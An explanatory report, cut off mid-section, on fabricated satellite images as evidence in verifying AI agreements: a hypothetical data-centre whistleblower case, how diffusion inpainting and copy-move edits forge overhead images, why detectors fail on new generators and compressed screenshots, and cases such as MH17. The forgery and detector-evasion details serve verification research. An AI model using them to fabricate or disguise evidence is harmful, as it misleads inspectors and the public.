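# Fabricated satellite images and independent acquisition as a check on them

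## Satellite images as support for an insider's allegation

A fabricated satellite image is an overhead picture that misrepresents what stood at a given place on a given date. Satellite images have served as evidence in arms control since 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed missile agreements that each side verified largely by satellite. Researchers have since proposed the same kind of check for agreements that would limit or track the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Inspectors would use the images to look for undeclared data centers, buildings full of computers on which developers train and run AI models. Someone who works at such a site might report it and attach a satellite image, but image generators can now produce a fake one in seconds. Inspectors can rely less on the attached image through independent acquisition, which means getting images of the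 same place directly from satellite operators or public archives rather than from the person who made the report.

### A hypothetical case

In an invented case, two states have signed an agreement that requires each to declare every data center above a certain size. An employee of a cloud-computing company in one of the states contacts the inspectors and alleges that the company runs a data center the state never declared. The employee supplies coordinates, a date (14 March) and an overhead image. The image shows a hall about 300 meters long and 80 meters wide, with rows of cooling units on its roof and a substation at one end (the fenced yard of transformers where high-voltage power enters a site).

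"Inspectors" here means whoever has to assess the allegation for the parties, whether an international body or a national agency. The "submitted image" is the picture the employee hands over.

### The agreement that the case presupposes

No such agreement is in force, as far as public reporting shows, and no inspectorate exists to receive the employee's image. The closest thing in late 2026 is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the US and Chinese governments agreed to in September. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The aims that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave for it, in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, do not include inspections. They are to prevent misunderstandings, share practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and open a channel for reporting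 serious incidents.

The two presidents then met in Shenzhen, where they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, and that President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) reports that a coalition of twenty states called for such a body in September, but the United States abstained.

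The literature on verification is about agreements that might be made. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) considers a "conditional, but plausible" case in which the United States and China must declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring, and would ask for managed access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach. Daley describes data centers and their power sources as visible physical infrastructure, which is why satellites are relevant.

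Three longer surveys discuss what satellites and whistleblowers could each contribute. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) class both as "national technical means", methods that a state can use with little or no access to the state it suspects. They expect commercial satellites to pick out specialized cooling units and the movement of computing equipment. They are most hopeful about infrared images, because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to mask. They also note that a violator could evade detection by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, disguising the site as a power plant or another heavy energy user, or spreading the computing over several smaller sites.

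In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) worry about that last option. They argue that inspectors should track AI chips from the factory onward and not rely on finding secret data centers, because developers can split one training run among distant sites, a method called distributed training. Twenty sites with 5,000 high-end chips each could together do the work of one site with 100,000. A single cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip when they wrote) draws about 6 megawatts, roughly the consumption of 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide that. Rough arithmetic supports them. With eight chips to a server, four servers to a rack and 3 square meters of floor per rack, 5,000 chips need under 500 square meters, before cooling and power equipment, compared with 24,000 square meters for the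 hall in the hypothetical case.

The most important limit of a submitted image is that, even if genuine, it may show only that the employee's hall is a large building that uses a lot of power and gets rid of a lot of heat. Most data centers have nothing to do with AI. In the same survey, Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 figure of more than 80 percent of data center power going to other work, though that share has probably fallen as companies have built more AI capacity. AI chips are not physically distinctive. Their cooling equipment might be, but Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could hide the difference fairly easily. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a violator could put the computers inside what looks like another kind of facility. A bank's data center could have the same rooftop cooling and substation as an AI developer's,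 and some factories and cold stores have both.

In a working paper that RAND released before formal peer review, Baker and colleagues name six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the others. Whistleblower programs are one of the six. Satellite and aerial images are among fifteen supplements, which are methods too narrow or too easy to circumvent to establish compliance on their own. The supplements still make hiding violations more expensive. A state that builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such work, and each extra contractor employs people who might talk.

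The surveys differ somewhat on whistleblower programs. Scher and Thiergart call them "likely to be effective" and point to strong precedent. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Developers of frontier models have listed hundreds of contributors per model (287 for GPT-4, 1,254 for Gemini), which favors the inspectors, but a state could confine the secret to a small, well-vetted group. The precedent also comes from a different setting. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions. The commission is a domestic regulator backed by national law, and an employee whose own government is hiding the site has no comparable protector.

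Wasil and colleagues warn that whistleblowers "may provide incomplete, biased, or false information". In a table, they list three remedies for this: national intelligence services, on-site inspections and financial records. Elsewhere in the table, they list satellite imagery as an unintrusive way to confirm what intelligence services report about suspected facilities. Inspectors could in principle use it to check a whistleblower's report too, and nuclear inspectors already use it to evaluate what states tell them.

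### What a satellite image consists of

An optical satellite image is a grid of numbers. Each cell, or pixel, records how much sunlight a patch of ground reflected toward the camera. The width of that patch is the ground sample distance, and it limits the smallest object that an analyst can recognize. For a camera pointing straight down it follows from three quantities:

ground sample distance = altitude × width of one detector element ÷ focal length

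A camera 600 kilometers up, with detector elements 8 micrometers wide and a focal length of 16 meters, has a ground sample distance of 600,000 × 0.000008 ÷ 16 = 0.3 meters, which is about the best that commercial optical satellites deliver. At that resolution, the hypothetical hall is 1,000 pixels long and about 267 wide, and a rooftop cooling unit of 12 by 2.5 meters covers 40 pixels by 8, enough for an analyst to recognize it and count the other units nearby. Sentinel-2, a European program whose images are free, has a ground sample distance of 10 meters in its sharpest bands. In its images, the hall covers 30 pixels by 8, and a cooling unit fills only about a quarter of one pixel, so it can't be distinguished from the roof. The free image can still show whether a building of that size stands there.

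(The pixel count of a file is a poor guide to any of this. Anyone can enlarge a coarse image so that it has more pixels, and the enlarged version contains no more information about the ground than the original did.)

Most imaging satellites fly a few hundred kilometers up, circle the Earth in about an hour and a half, and pass near both poles while the planet turns beneath them. Many optical satellites use a sun-synchronous orbit, crossing a given latitude at nearly the same local solar time on every pass, often in mid-morning. Shadows then change with the season but not much from one day to the next. The revisit time is the interval between opportunities to photograph the same place, though cloud can spoil any of them. For a pair of Sentinel-2 satellites, it is five days at the equator and less farther north and south, where their tracks overlap. High-resolution satellites photograph much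 narrower strips, but they can turn to look sideways, which makes the wait much shorter. The resulting images are slanted, with a coarser ground sample distance, and show the walls of buildings as well as the roofs.

Two other kinds of sensor record different physical quantities:

- Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Processing software combines the echoes from many points along the satellite's path, as if one very long antenna had received them, and this yields far finer detail than the satellite's real antenna could. Metal structures and right-angled corners return strong echoes, while calm water and smooth pavement return little. Transformers, fences and cooling units tend to come out bright, though an untrained viewer would hardly recognize them.
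- A thermal infrared image records heat that the ground and buildings emit. It can indicate whether equipment is running, which an ordinary photograph of a closed building cannot. Detail is the weak point. The thermal sensors on the current American Landsat satellites have a ground sample distance of 100 meters, so the hypothetical hall is three pixels long and less than one pixel wide, and its warmth blends with that of the ground on either side.

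The form in which inspectors receive an image also affects what they can do with it. A customer who buys an image from an operator gets the full data product, which usually has several color bands, including invisible near-infrared light, with 2,048 or more brightness levels in each. It comes with metadata that gives the satellite's name, the time of capture, the direction the camera pointed, the height of the sun, the formula for turning pixels into coordinates, and an identifier in the operator's catalog. A screenshot has only three color bands with 256 levels each and none of the operator's metadata, and the picture may have been cropped, resized or compressed before it was displayed.

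An employee who photographs a monitor in a restricted office, or saves a view from a public map site, has nothing better to send, so a screenshot is not a sign of forgery. Metadata are mostly text that a forger can type, and their presence alone proves nothing. They are useful because they commit the source to specific details. If the file gives a satellite, a time to the minute and a catalog number, the satellite's operator can look them up.

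### Archive images and new orders

The coordinates and the date may well be the most useful things the employee supplied, because they let the inspectors look for themselves. The inspectors can do this in two ways.

Archive images are dated images that an operator or a public program has already taken and stored. Landsat's archive goes back to 1972 and Sentinel-2's to 2015, while commercial operators keep sharper but patchier collections. In the hypothetical case, the inspectors would want images from before and after 14 March, but would not need one from that day. A hall 300 meters long takes many months to build and then stays in place, so a clear image from February and another from April would nearly always show whether it stood there in between. Cooling units are easier to add or remove, so the gap between images matters more for them.

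Tasking means ordering an operator to take a new image of a given place in a given period. The customer can usually choose the sensor and set limits on cloud and viewing angle, which an archive does not allow. But if the employee's report reached the inspectors in June, a new image could not show them the site before June, and a violator who had heard about the report would have had some time to alter what is visible from above.

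### Three kinds of false image

The submitted image can differ from what the employee claims in three ways, and each leaves different traces.

A wholly synthetic image is the output of a generative model. The hall, the roads around it and the fields beyond are all invented, even if the prompt described a real landscape. No satellite took the image, so no archive holds an original. If the source has attached coordinates, the surroundings in the image have to match the real ones there, down to the bends in the roads, and a text prompt alone gives a forger little control over that.

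An edited capture is a real satellite image that someone has altered, for example by adding a row of cooling units to an existing warehouse, pasting a substation into an empty field, or removing signs of an innocent use, such as lorries at loading bays. Everything outside the altered patch is real and will match other images of the place, so a comparison of only the general layout would miss the edit. The inspectors have to compare the particular objects on which the allegation rests.

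A mislabelled capture is a real, unaltered image with a false place or date. The employee's picture might show a legal, declared data center in a third country. Software that searches pixels for signs of generation or editing should find nothing wrong, because only the caption is false. Only information from outside the file can expose the false caption. A mislabelled capture is also the easiest of the three to make, since it needs no image generator or editing skill.

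### Who might plant one, and why

A rival state might want to frame a party to the agreement, either to have it found in violation and penalized or to trigger an inspection that could be used for spying. Daley recalls that inspections promised both assurance and opportunities for espionage during the 1963 test-ban negotiations, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Under the arrangement he imagines, evidence of noncompliance leads to a request for managed access. A state that wanted to learn what goes on in a building could therefore benefit from an image that made it look like a hidden data center, even if the inspectors found nothing forbidden there. Nuclear verification already has a channel through which such an image could arrive. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national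 agencies rather than through its own work. An inspectorate that depends on tips from interested governments has to expect that some of them will be false.

A source acting alone can also fabricate evidence for money, out of a grudge, or to gain protection abroad. Wasil and colleagues propose financial rewards for whistleblowers who provide "verified information", a condition that takes away some of the incentive to invent. It does less to deter a truthful source who fabricates an image in order to be believed. For example, an employee who has walked through the hall every day for a year but has no satellite image of it may generate one as an illustration, or use a picture of a similar building, without saying so.

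A violating state that expects a true allegation might also want a bad image attached to it. Through an intermediary, the state could give the employee a picture with a flaw that competent analysts are sure to find. The employee would forward it in good faith, the analysts would find the flaw, and the state would denounce the whole report as a forgery. Even if the inspectors kept the case open, the state would have gained weeks to move equipment.

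The rival and the lying employee hope that nobody will notice the forgery, whereas the violator needs someone to notice it. An obvious defect is therefore hard to interpret, because it may be a careless liar's mistake or something a careful liar put there on purpose.

### Is the image real, and is the allegation true?

The inspectors face two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the submitted image is an authentic capture of the stated place on the stated date. The second is whether the allegation is true and there is an undeclared data center at that place.

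An authentic image does not by itself prove the allegation. Even if the image is a real capture of the right coordinates on 14 March, the hall may be a cold store, or a data center that handles insurance claims and falls outside the agreement. The state may also have declared the hall under another name. Or the hall may be a physical decoy, built or painted on the ground, which would appear in an authentic image too.

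A fabricated image also doesn't show that the allegation is false. A truthful employee may have made up an image to illustrate the claim, or the violator may have given the employee a flawed one. In both cases the image is worthless as evidence, but the data center exists. In the second case, the violator hopes that inspectors will detect the forgery and close the file.

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how many times more probable the observation is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. A ratio well above one is evidence for the claim, a ratio well below one is evidence against it, and a ratio near one barely changes the claim's probability.

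The same observation can have very different likelihood ratios for whether the file is authentic and whether the allegation is true. A visible editing seam around the cooling units is strong evidence against the file's authenticity. How strongly it counts against the allegation depends on how often true and false allegations each come with doctored images, and nobody seems to have measured either rate. A new image of the coordinates from a satellite the source does not control avoids this problem, because what it shows does not depend on the source's honesty or motives.

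## Laboratory and informal tests of fake overhead images

Diffusion models, now the most widely used image generators, can draw new parts of a picture to match the old ones, so a forged image may have no visible seam for inspectors to find. Researchers have tested how well people and software recognize such forgeries. None of the tests reproduces an inspector's situation, but their results consistently show that examining the file alone is weak protection, especially when the forger started from a real satellite image.

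### How a diffusion model produces an overhead image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. To train one, developers take a real image and mix in more and more random noise until nothing of the picture is left. At each stage, the mixture is

noisy image = √a × original image + √(1 − a) × random noise

where a falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost nothing but noise). The network receives the mixture and estimates the noise in it. The developers compare the estimate with the noise they actually added and adjust the network to reduce the error, over a very large number of images.

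To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing part of the estimated noise each time. The starting noise contains no picture, so the network's estimates gradually create one. Another network converts the user's text into numbers that steer each step, so the same starting noise can become a harbor or a wheat field depending on the text. Stable Diffusion, whose code and weights are public, does this on a compressed version of the image and expands the result into pixels at the end, which saves a lot of computing.

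General-purpose models often fail to produce an overhead view, so researchers fine-tune them, which means training them further on the kind of images they want. Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, did this for nuclear verification. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 202 overhead images of 185 nuclear power plants. They also fine-tuned it on six rotated and zoomed versions of a single image of the Neckarwestheim plant in Germany. With a method called DreamBooth, the single-plant model could show Neckarwestheim in other seasons, landscapes and times of day. The method kept a site's distinctive features best when it had few input images. A forger who wants to show a particular building in another place may therefore need only one good picture of it.

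### Editing a real base image

A forger who starts from a real image of the coordinates, the base image, does not have to reproduce the surroundings from a text prompt. The color of the crops, the haze and the slight blur of the camera are right too, because a satellite recorded them. Existing shadows show where the sun stood, and an editing model can give a new building a shadow to match. (The base image also keeps its true date, which helps inspectors who compare it with dated archives.)

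Inpainting replaces part of a picture with generated content. In *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States used RSPaint, a diffusion model that takes a base image, a mask marking the area to replace, and a picture of the object to insert. The model had two weaknesses that matter for satellite images. Objects tended to expand to fill the mask, and the results were poor unless the mask covered 15 to 30 percent of the picture.

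The researchers dealt with the swelling by making the mask the same size in meters as the real object. For the other problem, they cut a smaller window out of the large image, edited it, and put it back. For the hypothetical hall, which is 1,000 by 267 pixels, the window would be a square 1,000 to 1,300 pixels across. They also chose each location by hand to avoid putting a building in the middle of a road. The work was so slow that the finished dataset contains only 30 forged images, 10 of them inpainted.

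Older methods need no AI. A splice copies pixels from one image into another, while a copy-move edit duplicates something within the same image. For a forger who wants to make a warehouse look like a data center, copy-move has an advantage if the roof already has a few cooling units on it. Copies of those units have the right sharpness, and their shadows fall the right way. In a larger dataset from the same laboratory, Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, softened the edges of many edits with a weighted average:

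final pixel = α × new pixel + (1 − α) × original pixel

The weight α is close to 1 well inside the edited patch and falls smoothly to 0 outside it, so the patch has no sharp seam.

An editing model can also leave no boundary between altered and original pixels, because its output redraws every pixel, including those that look unchanged. There is a boundary if the forger pastes only the new hall from that output into the original file, since the rest of the file keeps its original pixels.

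### Tests with human raters

Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann tested human judgment on aerial images of American cities, not on their images of nuclear plants. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion in three ways on a collection of 2,100 aerial images, which covers 21 kinds of land use at a resolution of about 30 centimeters. They took 210 generated images from each method, along with 210 real ones. Four untrained raters labelled the images as real or fake, with one label per image. A technical error lost four labels, leaving 836.

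The raters judged 75 percent of the real images to be real, compared with 57 percent of the images from the best method, which used captioned images to retrain the part of the model that removes noise. They judged 55 percent of the DreamBooth images to be real, and 33 percent of those from textual inversion, which teaches the model a new word without changing the part that makes images.

For the best method, a "looks real" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.3. Inspectors who initially thought an image equally likely to be real or generated would raise their estimate that it is real only from 50 to 57 percent after hearing this verdict. A "looks fake" verdict has a ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about 0.6, and would change their estimate slightly more, from 50 to 37 percent.

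The ratio of 1.3 is a rough estimate. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.5, and that calculation treats the 418 labels as independent, although only four people supplied them. None of the four was an expert in satellite images, and experts would probably have done better. But the generator was an early version of Stable Diffusion, and newer ones make fewer visible mistakes. The test therefore doesn't show how well an expert would do against a current model.

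A larger study from the same group came closer to the hypothetical case because its raters looked at images of an industrial site. Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery for Rare Objects*, collected 16,125 ratings of real and generated images of nuclear plants from 447 people on a crowdsourcing platform. On a scale from 1 (unrealistic) to 5 (realistic), the real images averaged 3.75 and the best generation method averaged 3.50. Scores for individual images varied by more than that difference. If the reported spreads are standard deviations and the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen real image would score higher than a randomly chosen fake one only about 61% of the time.

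Textual inversion was the best method this time, though it had come last in the land-use test. Rankings of generation methods evidently do not carry over from one kind of scene to another.

The same study also shows that, in 2024, controlling the layout of a fake image made it less realistic. The researchers built three fictional power plants in a game engine and made the image model follow those layouts. The resulting images received average realism ratings between 2.29 and 3.02. The researchers concluded that it was still very difficult to control specific details or to show exactly the same facility twice. That would have hampered a forger who had to supply several consistent views of one site. Editing a real image avoids much of this difficulty, since the base image fixes the layout of everything except the addition.

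Studies of ordinary photographs give some idea of how much experience and training help. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, tested 165 people on difficult pictures. They averaged 54 percent accuracy, close to guessing, though they spent only about seven seconds on each picture. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government intelligence analysts unlimited time to judge photographs of people. The analysts did better, with 72 percent accuracy before a 30-minute training session and 9 percentage points higher after it.

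If the analysts had erred equally often on real and generated pictures, 72 percent accuracy would mean a likelihood ratio of 0.72 ÷ 0.28, or about 2.6, which is still weak evidence. Their training might help less with satellite images, because part of it concerned hands, eyes and teeth, which don't appear in an overhead view of a data center. Some other lessons could transfer, such as checking for inconsistent shadows and equipment that could not work as drawn. Most of the analysts' gain came from recognizing real photographs as real, which would matter to an honest employee.

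### The Google Earth image tool

On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, its free collection of satellite, aerial and three-dimensional views. Horowitz (2026) told users in the launch post, *Transform any place with Nano Banana in Google Earth*, to zoom in to a place, press "create image" and type what they wanted to see. The generator used the Nano Banana 2 model and worked from Google's own images of the place. One suggested use was to fill an empty lot in Tokyo with a shopping district. Users could therefore edit a real base image by typing one sentence, often in about a minute, whereas the Oak Ridge researchers had done this carefully by hand.

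Henk van Ess, a researcher who specializes in checking online images, tried Google Earth's new AI the same day. He made satellite images that added a nuclear plant to Iran, refugees to the Mexican border, a fatal crash to an Amsterdam street and a hospital with a bomb crater to Gaza. "Nothing was refused," he told NPR. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) reports that its own reporters made images of Iran's Kharg Island on fire and the US Capitol flooded. 404 Media's *Google Earth's New AI Lets Anyone Fabricate Completely Bullshit Satellite Images* covered van Ess's examples and added others, including a blast crater and a homeless encampment in Los Angeles.

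Matt Korda, who studies nuclear weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, made the fake closest to what a forger in an arms-control case would want. In the Federation's *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), he put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one and asked readers which was which. A silo is a small, standardized structure that analysts identify by its shape, and the tool that made the fake had a real one in the same picture to imitate. Korda did not report how many readers guessed correctly.

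Google replied that it blocked images on harmful topics and that every generated image carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that people could check with Google's Gemini app or Google Lens. The block would hardly affect the hypothetical case, because a request for a large hall with cooling units on its roof looks harmless and resembles the building projects for which Google advertised the tool.

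Korda objected that casual viewers would never bother to check for the watermark, but inspectors would check routinely, so it would help them more. If they find it, they have strong evidence that Google's software produced or altered at least part of the picture. Inspectors would still have to ask what the software changed, since an employee who only sharpened a blurred screenshot with an AI tool might leave the same mark. A missing watermark means much less, because the forger may have used another company's generator. The BBC found that the check worked on images from Google Earth but that users could get around it, according to PetaPixel's *Google Earth Pulls AI Image Generator After Users Created Misleading Images* (2026).

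Software that looks for signs of AI generation without relying on a watermark did badly in the only reported trial. Van Ess posted a screen recording of his fake images, and a popular AI detector from another company put the probability that AI had made it at 0.8 percent, according to Tech Brew's *Google Earth, now with a side of potentially harmful fantasy*. One recording can't establish an error rate, but it resembles what an inspector might receive, because a screen recording loses some of the original file's detail.

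Google withdrew the tool on 31 July, about a day after the launch, and said it would return with stronger safeguards. Axios' *Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry* quotes the company's statement that generated images "didn't appear in the main Google Earth experience for others to see". This detail matters most to inspectors, because it means that only the user who made a fake and anyone who received a copy could see it. An inspector who opened Google Earth and went to van Ess's coordinates in Iran would have seen the real ground, with no nuclear plant.

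The people who tried the tool published images that impressed them without counting the failures, and nobody ran a blind test with real images mixed in, so the episode was a demonstration rather than an experiment. Withdrawing the tool did not remove the ability to make such fakes. Anyone can take a screenshot from Google Earth and alter it with a separate AI tool or Photoshop, as The Decoder's *Google handed users the easiest possible tool for fake satellite imagery* noted, and fakes made from such images had already circulated in wartime.

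### How detectors for satellite images perform

A detector is a program that estimates whether an image was made by a generator. Developers train a neural network on images labelled real or fake, so what the detector can recognise depends on which fakes they collected. *An Overview on the Generation and Detection* (Abady, Cannas and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, reported that many detectors made for ordinary photographs perform poorly on satellite images. Many satellites build up a picture in long strips as they move, and operators then correct it for the sensor and the terrain, so genuine satellite images lack some of the regularities of genuine photographs.

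An early collection of fake satellite images, from Zhao and colleagues' *Deep fake geography?* (2021), contains 4,032 real images and 4,032 fakes. The team made the fakes with a generative adversarial network (GAN), the leading technique before diffusion. In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. The team used CycleGAN, a version that translates one kind of image into another, to redraw a city in the style of a different one.

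Detectors have scored very well on fakes of that generation. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) compared two kinds of network on a dataset of 138,064 images, which combined Zhao and colleagues' images with a much larger set also made by a GAN. The convolutional network, ResNet-50, starts by analyzing small neighborhoods of pixels, while the vision transformer divides the image into patches and can relate distant patches to one another. The transformer classified 95.11 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 87.02 percent for the convolutional network. Yerzhanuly attributes the difference to the transformer's ability to detect faults that extend across a whole image, such as cloned patches of forest or roads that don't connect. The convolutional network sometimes misclassified real deserts and cloudy seas as fake.

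The test images came from the same two collections as the training images, so the 95 percent figure applies only to fakes from generators already represented in the detector's training data. None of the fakes came from a diffusion model. They were also rather easy to detect. In the older collections, Arndt, Varshney and colleagues found blurring, warped shapes and web logos that make the fakes obvious.

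Arndt and colleagues at Oak Ridge trained five detectors on Zhao and colleagues' images, then tested them on other images from that collection and on the GDD collection. GDD has 18,410 images, including real ones from six sources, fakes from eight recent generators, and several kinds of edit. The detectors scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on Zhao and colleagues' images, but between 0.45 and 0.64 on GDD. Guessing would score 0.50.

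Detectors trained on GDD itself did better, but their scores still fell when the test images differed from the training images. The table shows the share of images each detector classified correctly in Arndt and colleagues' tests.

| Detector | Familiar generators and real-image sources | New generators | New generators and new real-image sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| DINOv3-sup | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
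| Co-SPY | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| SimLBR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| UnivFD | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The last column resembles an inspector's position, because a source will not say which generator made the image and may have taken the base image from anywhere. The most accurate detector in that column, DINOv3-sup, flagged 72 percent of the fakes and 7 percent of the real images. A flag from it is therefore useful evidence of a fake, with a likelihood ratio of about 11. A pass favors a real image by a ratio of about 3.3 (0.93 ÷ 0.28).

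Those averages combine very different results for different generators. DINOv3-sup missed only 9 of 333 images that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had made from text, but 232 of 333 from RSPaint, which edits a base image. Some of the Stable Diffusion images had giveaways such as symmetry about the center of the picture or tiny buildings laid out in a grid. Against RSPaint, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.93 ÷ 0.70, about 1.3, which is no better than the verdict of the four untrained raters in 2024. The two models also differ in other ways, so editing may not explain the whole gap. But among the generators that the detectors had trained on, the one whose fakes were hardest to detect was also designed to alter real scenes, in that case to simulate disaster damage.

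### Why the scores fall

Every generator leaves slight statistical traces in its images, such as an unusual texture or a regular pattern from enlarging a small image. A detector can score well in training by relying on the traces of the generators it has seen, without learning anything common to all fakes. A new generator leaves different traces, so the detector scores lower on its images.

Detectors also make the opposite error, flagging real images from an unfamiliar source as fake. Co-SPY flagged 272 of 333 real images (82 percent) from the OrbitalNet collection and 83 percent of the fakes in the same test, so inspectors could learn nothing from its flag on an image of that kind. OrbitalNet's images came from the same four satellite models as much of the training material, so an unfamiliar camera can't be the cause. The hardest examples had clouds, low contrast or landscapes without buildings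 and trees. When Arndt and colleagues increased the contrast of the OrbitalNet images, false alarms fell from 87 to 63 for SimLBR and from 100 to 81 for AIDE, but rose from 40 to 44 for DINOv3-sup. Changing only the contrast can therefore reverse a detector's result, and an honest employee's screenshot might have been through several such changes.

Compression and resizing mostly destroy evidence. A generator leaves its faintest traces in an image's finest detail, and JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice. Shrinking an image has a similar effect because it averages neighboring pixels. Kamali and colleagues cite several studies in which cropping, compressing or resizing sharply reduced detectors' accuracy. Developers can prepare a detector for this by compressing and blurring some of its training images, as they did for AIDE and UnivFD, but the GDD tests don't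 measure how well that works on a screenshot.

A small edit is also hard to detect because it covers so few pixels. Yerzhanuly's detectors shrink every test image to 224 pixels on each side. If the hypothetical image were 2,000 pixels square, a cooling unit of 40 pixels by 8 would shrink to about 4.5 pixels by 1, too small to show much sign of editing. Even at full size, a detector that gives one score to the whole picture would have to base it on a few hundred altered pixels among millions of authentic ones.

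Researchers detect local edits with a separate kind of software, which marks the pixels it classifies as altered. They score it with F1, which combines the share of marked pixels that are altered with the share of altered pixels that are marked; a perfect score is 1. A version of TruFor, a leading program of this kind, scored 0.951 on an older collection of edited satellite images after training on it, but only 0.266 on GDD's edits. TruFor as released, with no training on satellite edits, scored 0.620 on GDD's edits. Training on GDD raised that score to 0.795, though the test edits were made by the same methods as the training edits. When Arndt and colleagues tested the GDD-trained version on the older collection, which it had not been trained on, it scored only 0.411.

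The method researchers used to make an edit mattered more than its size. Even after training on GDD, TruFor had the most trouble with objects duplicated within the same image and with images that an editing model had completely redrawn. A forger making the hypothetical image might well use either method, copying real cooling units along a roof or submitting the entire image that an editing tool produced.

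These results make the 0.8 percent score for van Ess's recording less surprising. Nano Banana 2 is not among the generators in any of these collections, the fake was an edit of real Google imagery, and the detector analyzed only a screen recording of it. Benchmarks usually leave out at least one of these difficulties. In a test cited by Kamali and colleagues, leading public detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77 on fakes that had circulated online. Inspectors should expect results closer to those than to 95 percent.

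### The lack of tests on data centers

None of these studies reports results for data centers, cooling plants or electrical substations. The nuclear plants that Nguyen, Hoster and colleagues used are the nearest substitute, though a loose one. Many nuclear plants have large cooling towers or reactor domes that even an untrained rater may recognize. A data center is a plain, box-shaped building with repeated equipment on or around it, and few people have a clear idea of what one should look like from above.

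The difference could make detection harder or easier. People and software recognize generated images partly by repetition, but real data centers have long rows of identical cooling units, so a real image might look suspicious and a fake one plausible. Bare roofs on newly cleared land also resemble the featureless scenes that caused false alarms in the GDD tests. But an engineer might notice a substation with no power line leading to it, or cooling units packed too tightly for air to reach them. Someone could test this cheaply by mixing real images of declared data centers with edited images of warehouses, saving them all as screenshots, and asking both engineers and detectors to sort them.

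## Documented false satellite images and how they were exposed

False satellite images have appeared in several conflicts, and people exposed them mostly by finding other images of the same place. Software that searches a file for traces of editing helped less, and in the best-documented case its results were the weakest part of the evidence.

### Russia's images after the downing of flight MH17

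On 17 July 2014, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, where government forces were fighting Russian-backed separatists. All 298 people on board died. Four days later, Russia's defense ministry showed six satellite images at a press conference and suggested that Ukraine was responsible. The suspected weapon was the Buk, an anti-aircraft missile fired from a tracked vehicle.

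The argument rested mainly on two pairs of images. One pair showed a Ukrainian base northwest of Donetsk, with a Buk launcher in the yard on 14 July but not on 17 July. The other showed a field near the village of Zaroshchenske, with two launchers on 17 July and none a day later. If the dates were right, a Ukrainian crew could have left its base, fired from the field and driven off.

Ukraine's security service called the images fakes on 30 July, nine days after the press conference. The ministry rejected this on 1 August and released a sharper copy of one field image. The most detailed public analysis came ten months later from Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts using publicly available material. Its *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015) compared the ministry's pictures with Google Earth, which stores dated older views of a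 place.

The most useful clues were changes that normally go in only one direction. At the base, a parked vehicle was leaking a liquid, probably oil. Google Earth's image of 30 May showed no pool beside it. The ministry's "14 July" image showed a small pool and its "17 July" image a larger one, but Google Earth's image of 19 June showed a pool that was larger still. Both of the ministry's images were therefore taken between 30 May and 19 June, about a month before their stated dates. Changes in the vegetation indicated the same period. Google Earth also showed that dark patches of soil in the ministry's "17 July" image of the field had faded by 16 July, so Bellingcat concluded that this image was taken no later than 14 July.

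The images were therefore at least mislabelled captures. Whether someone had also edited what they showed was harder to establish.

### The dispute over error-level analysis

Bellingcat also claimed that someone had digitally altered the pictures, citing in part metadata that named Adobe Photoshop. The metadata is weak evidence, because the ministry had added labels and enlarged details for its presentation, and Photoshop is an ordinary tool for such work.

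The rest of the evidence came from error-level analysis. Because JPEG compression discards detail, each save can change the pixels slightly. For this test, software saves the file once more and measures how much each pixel changes:

error level = | pixel value in the file − value of the same pixel after another save |

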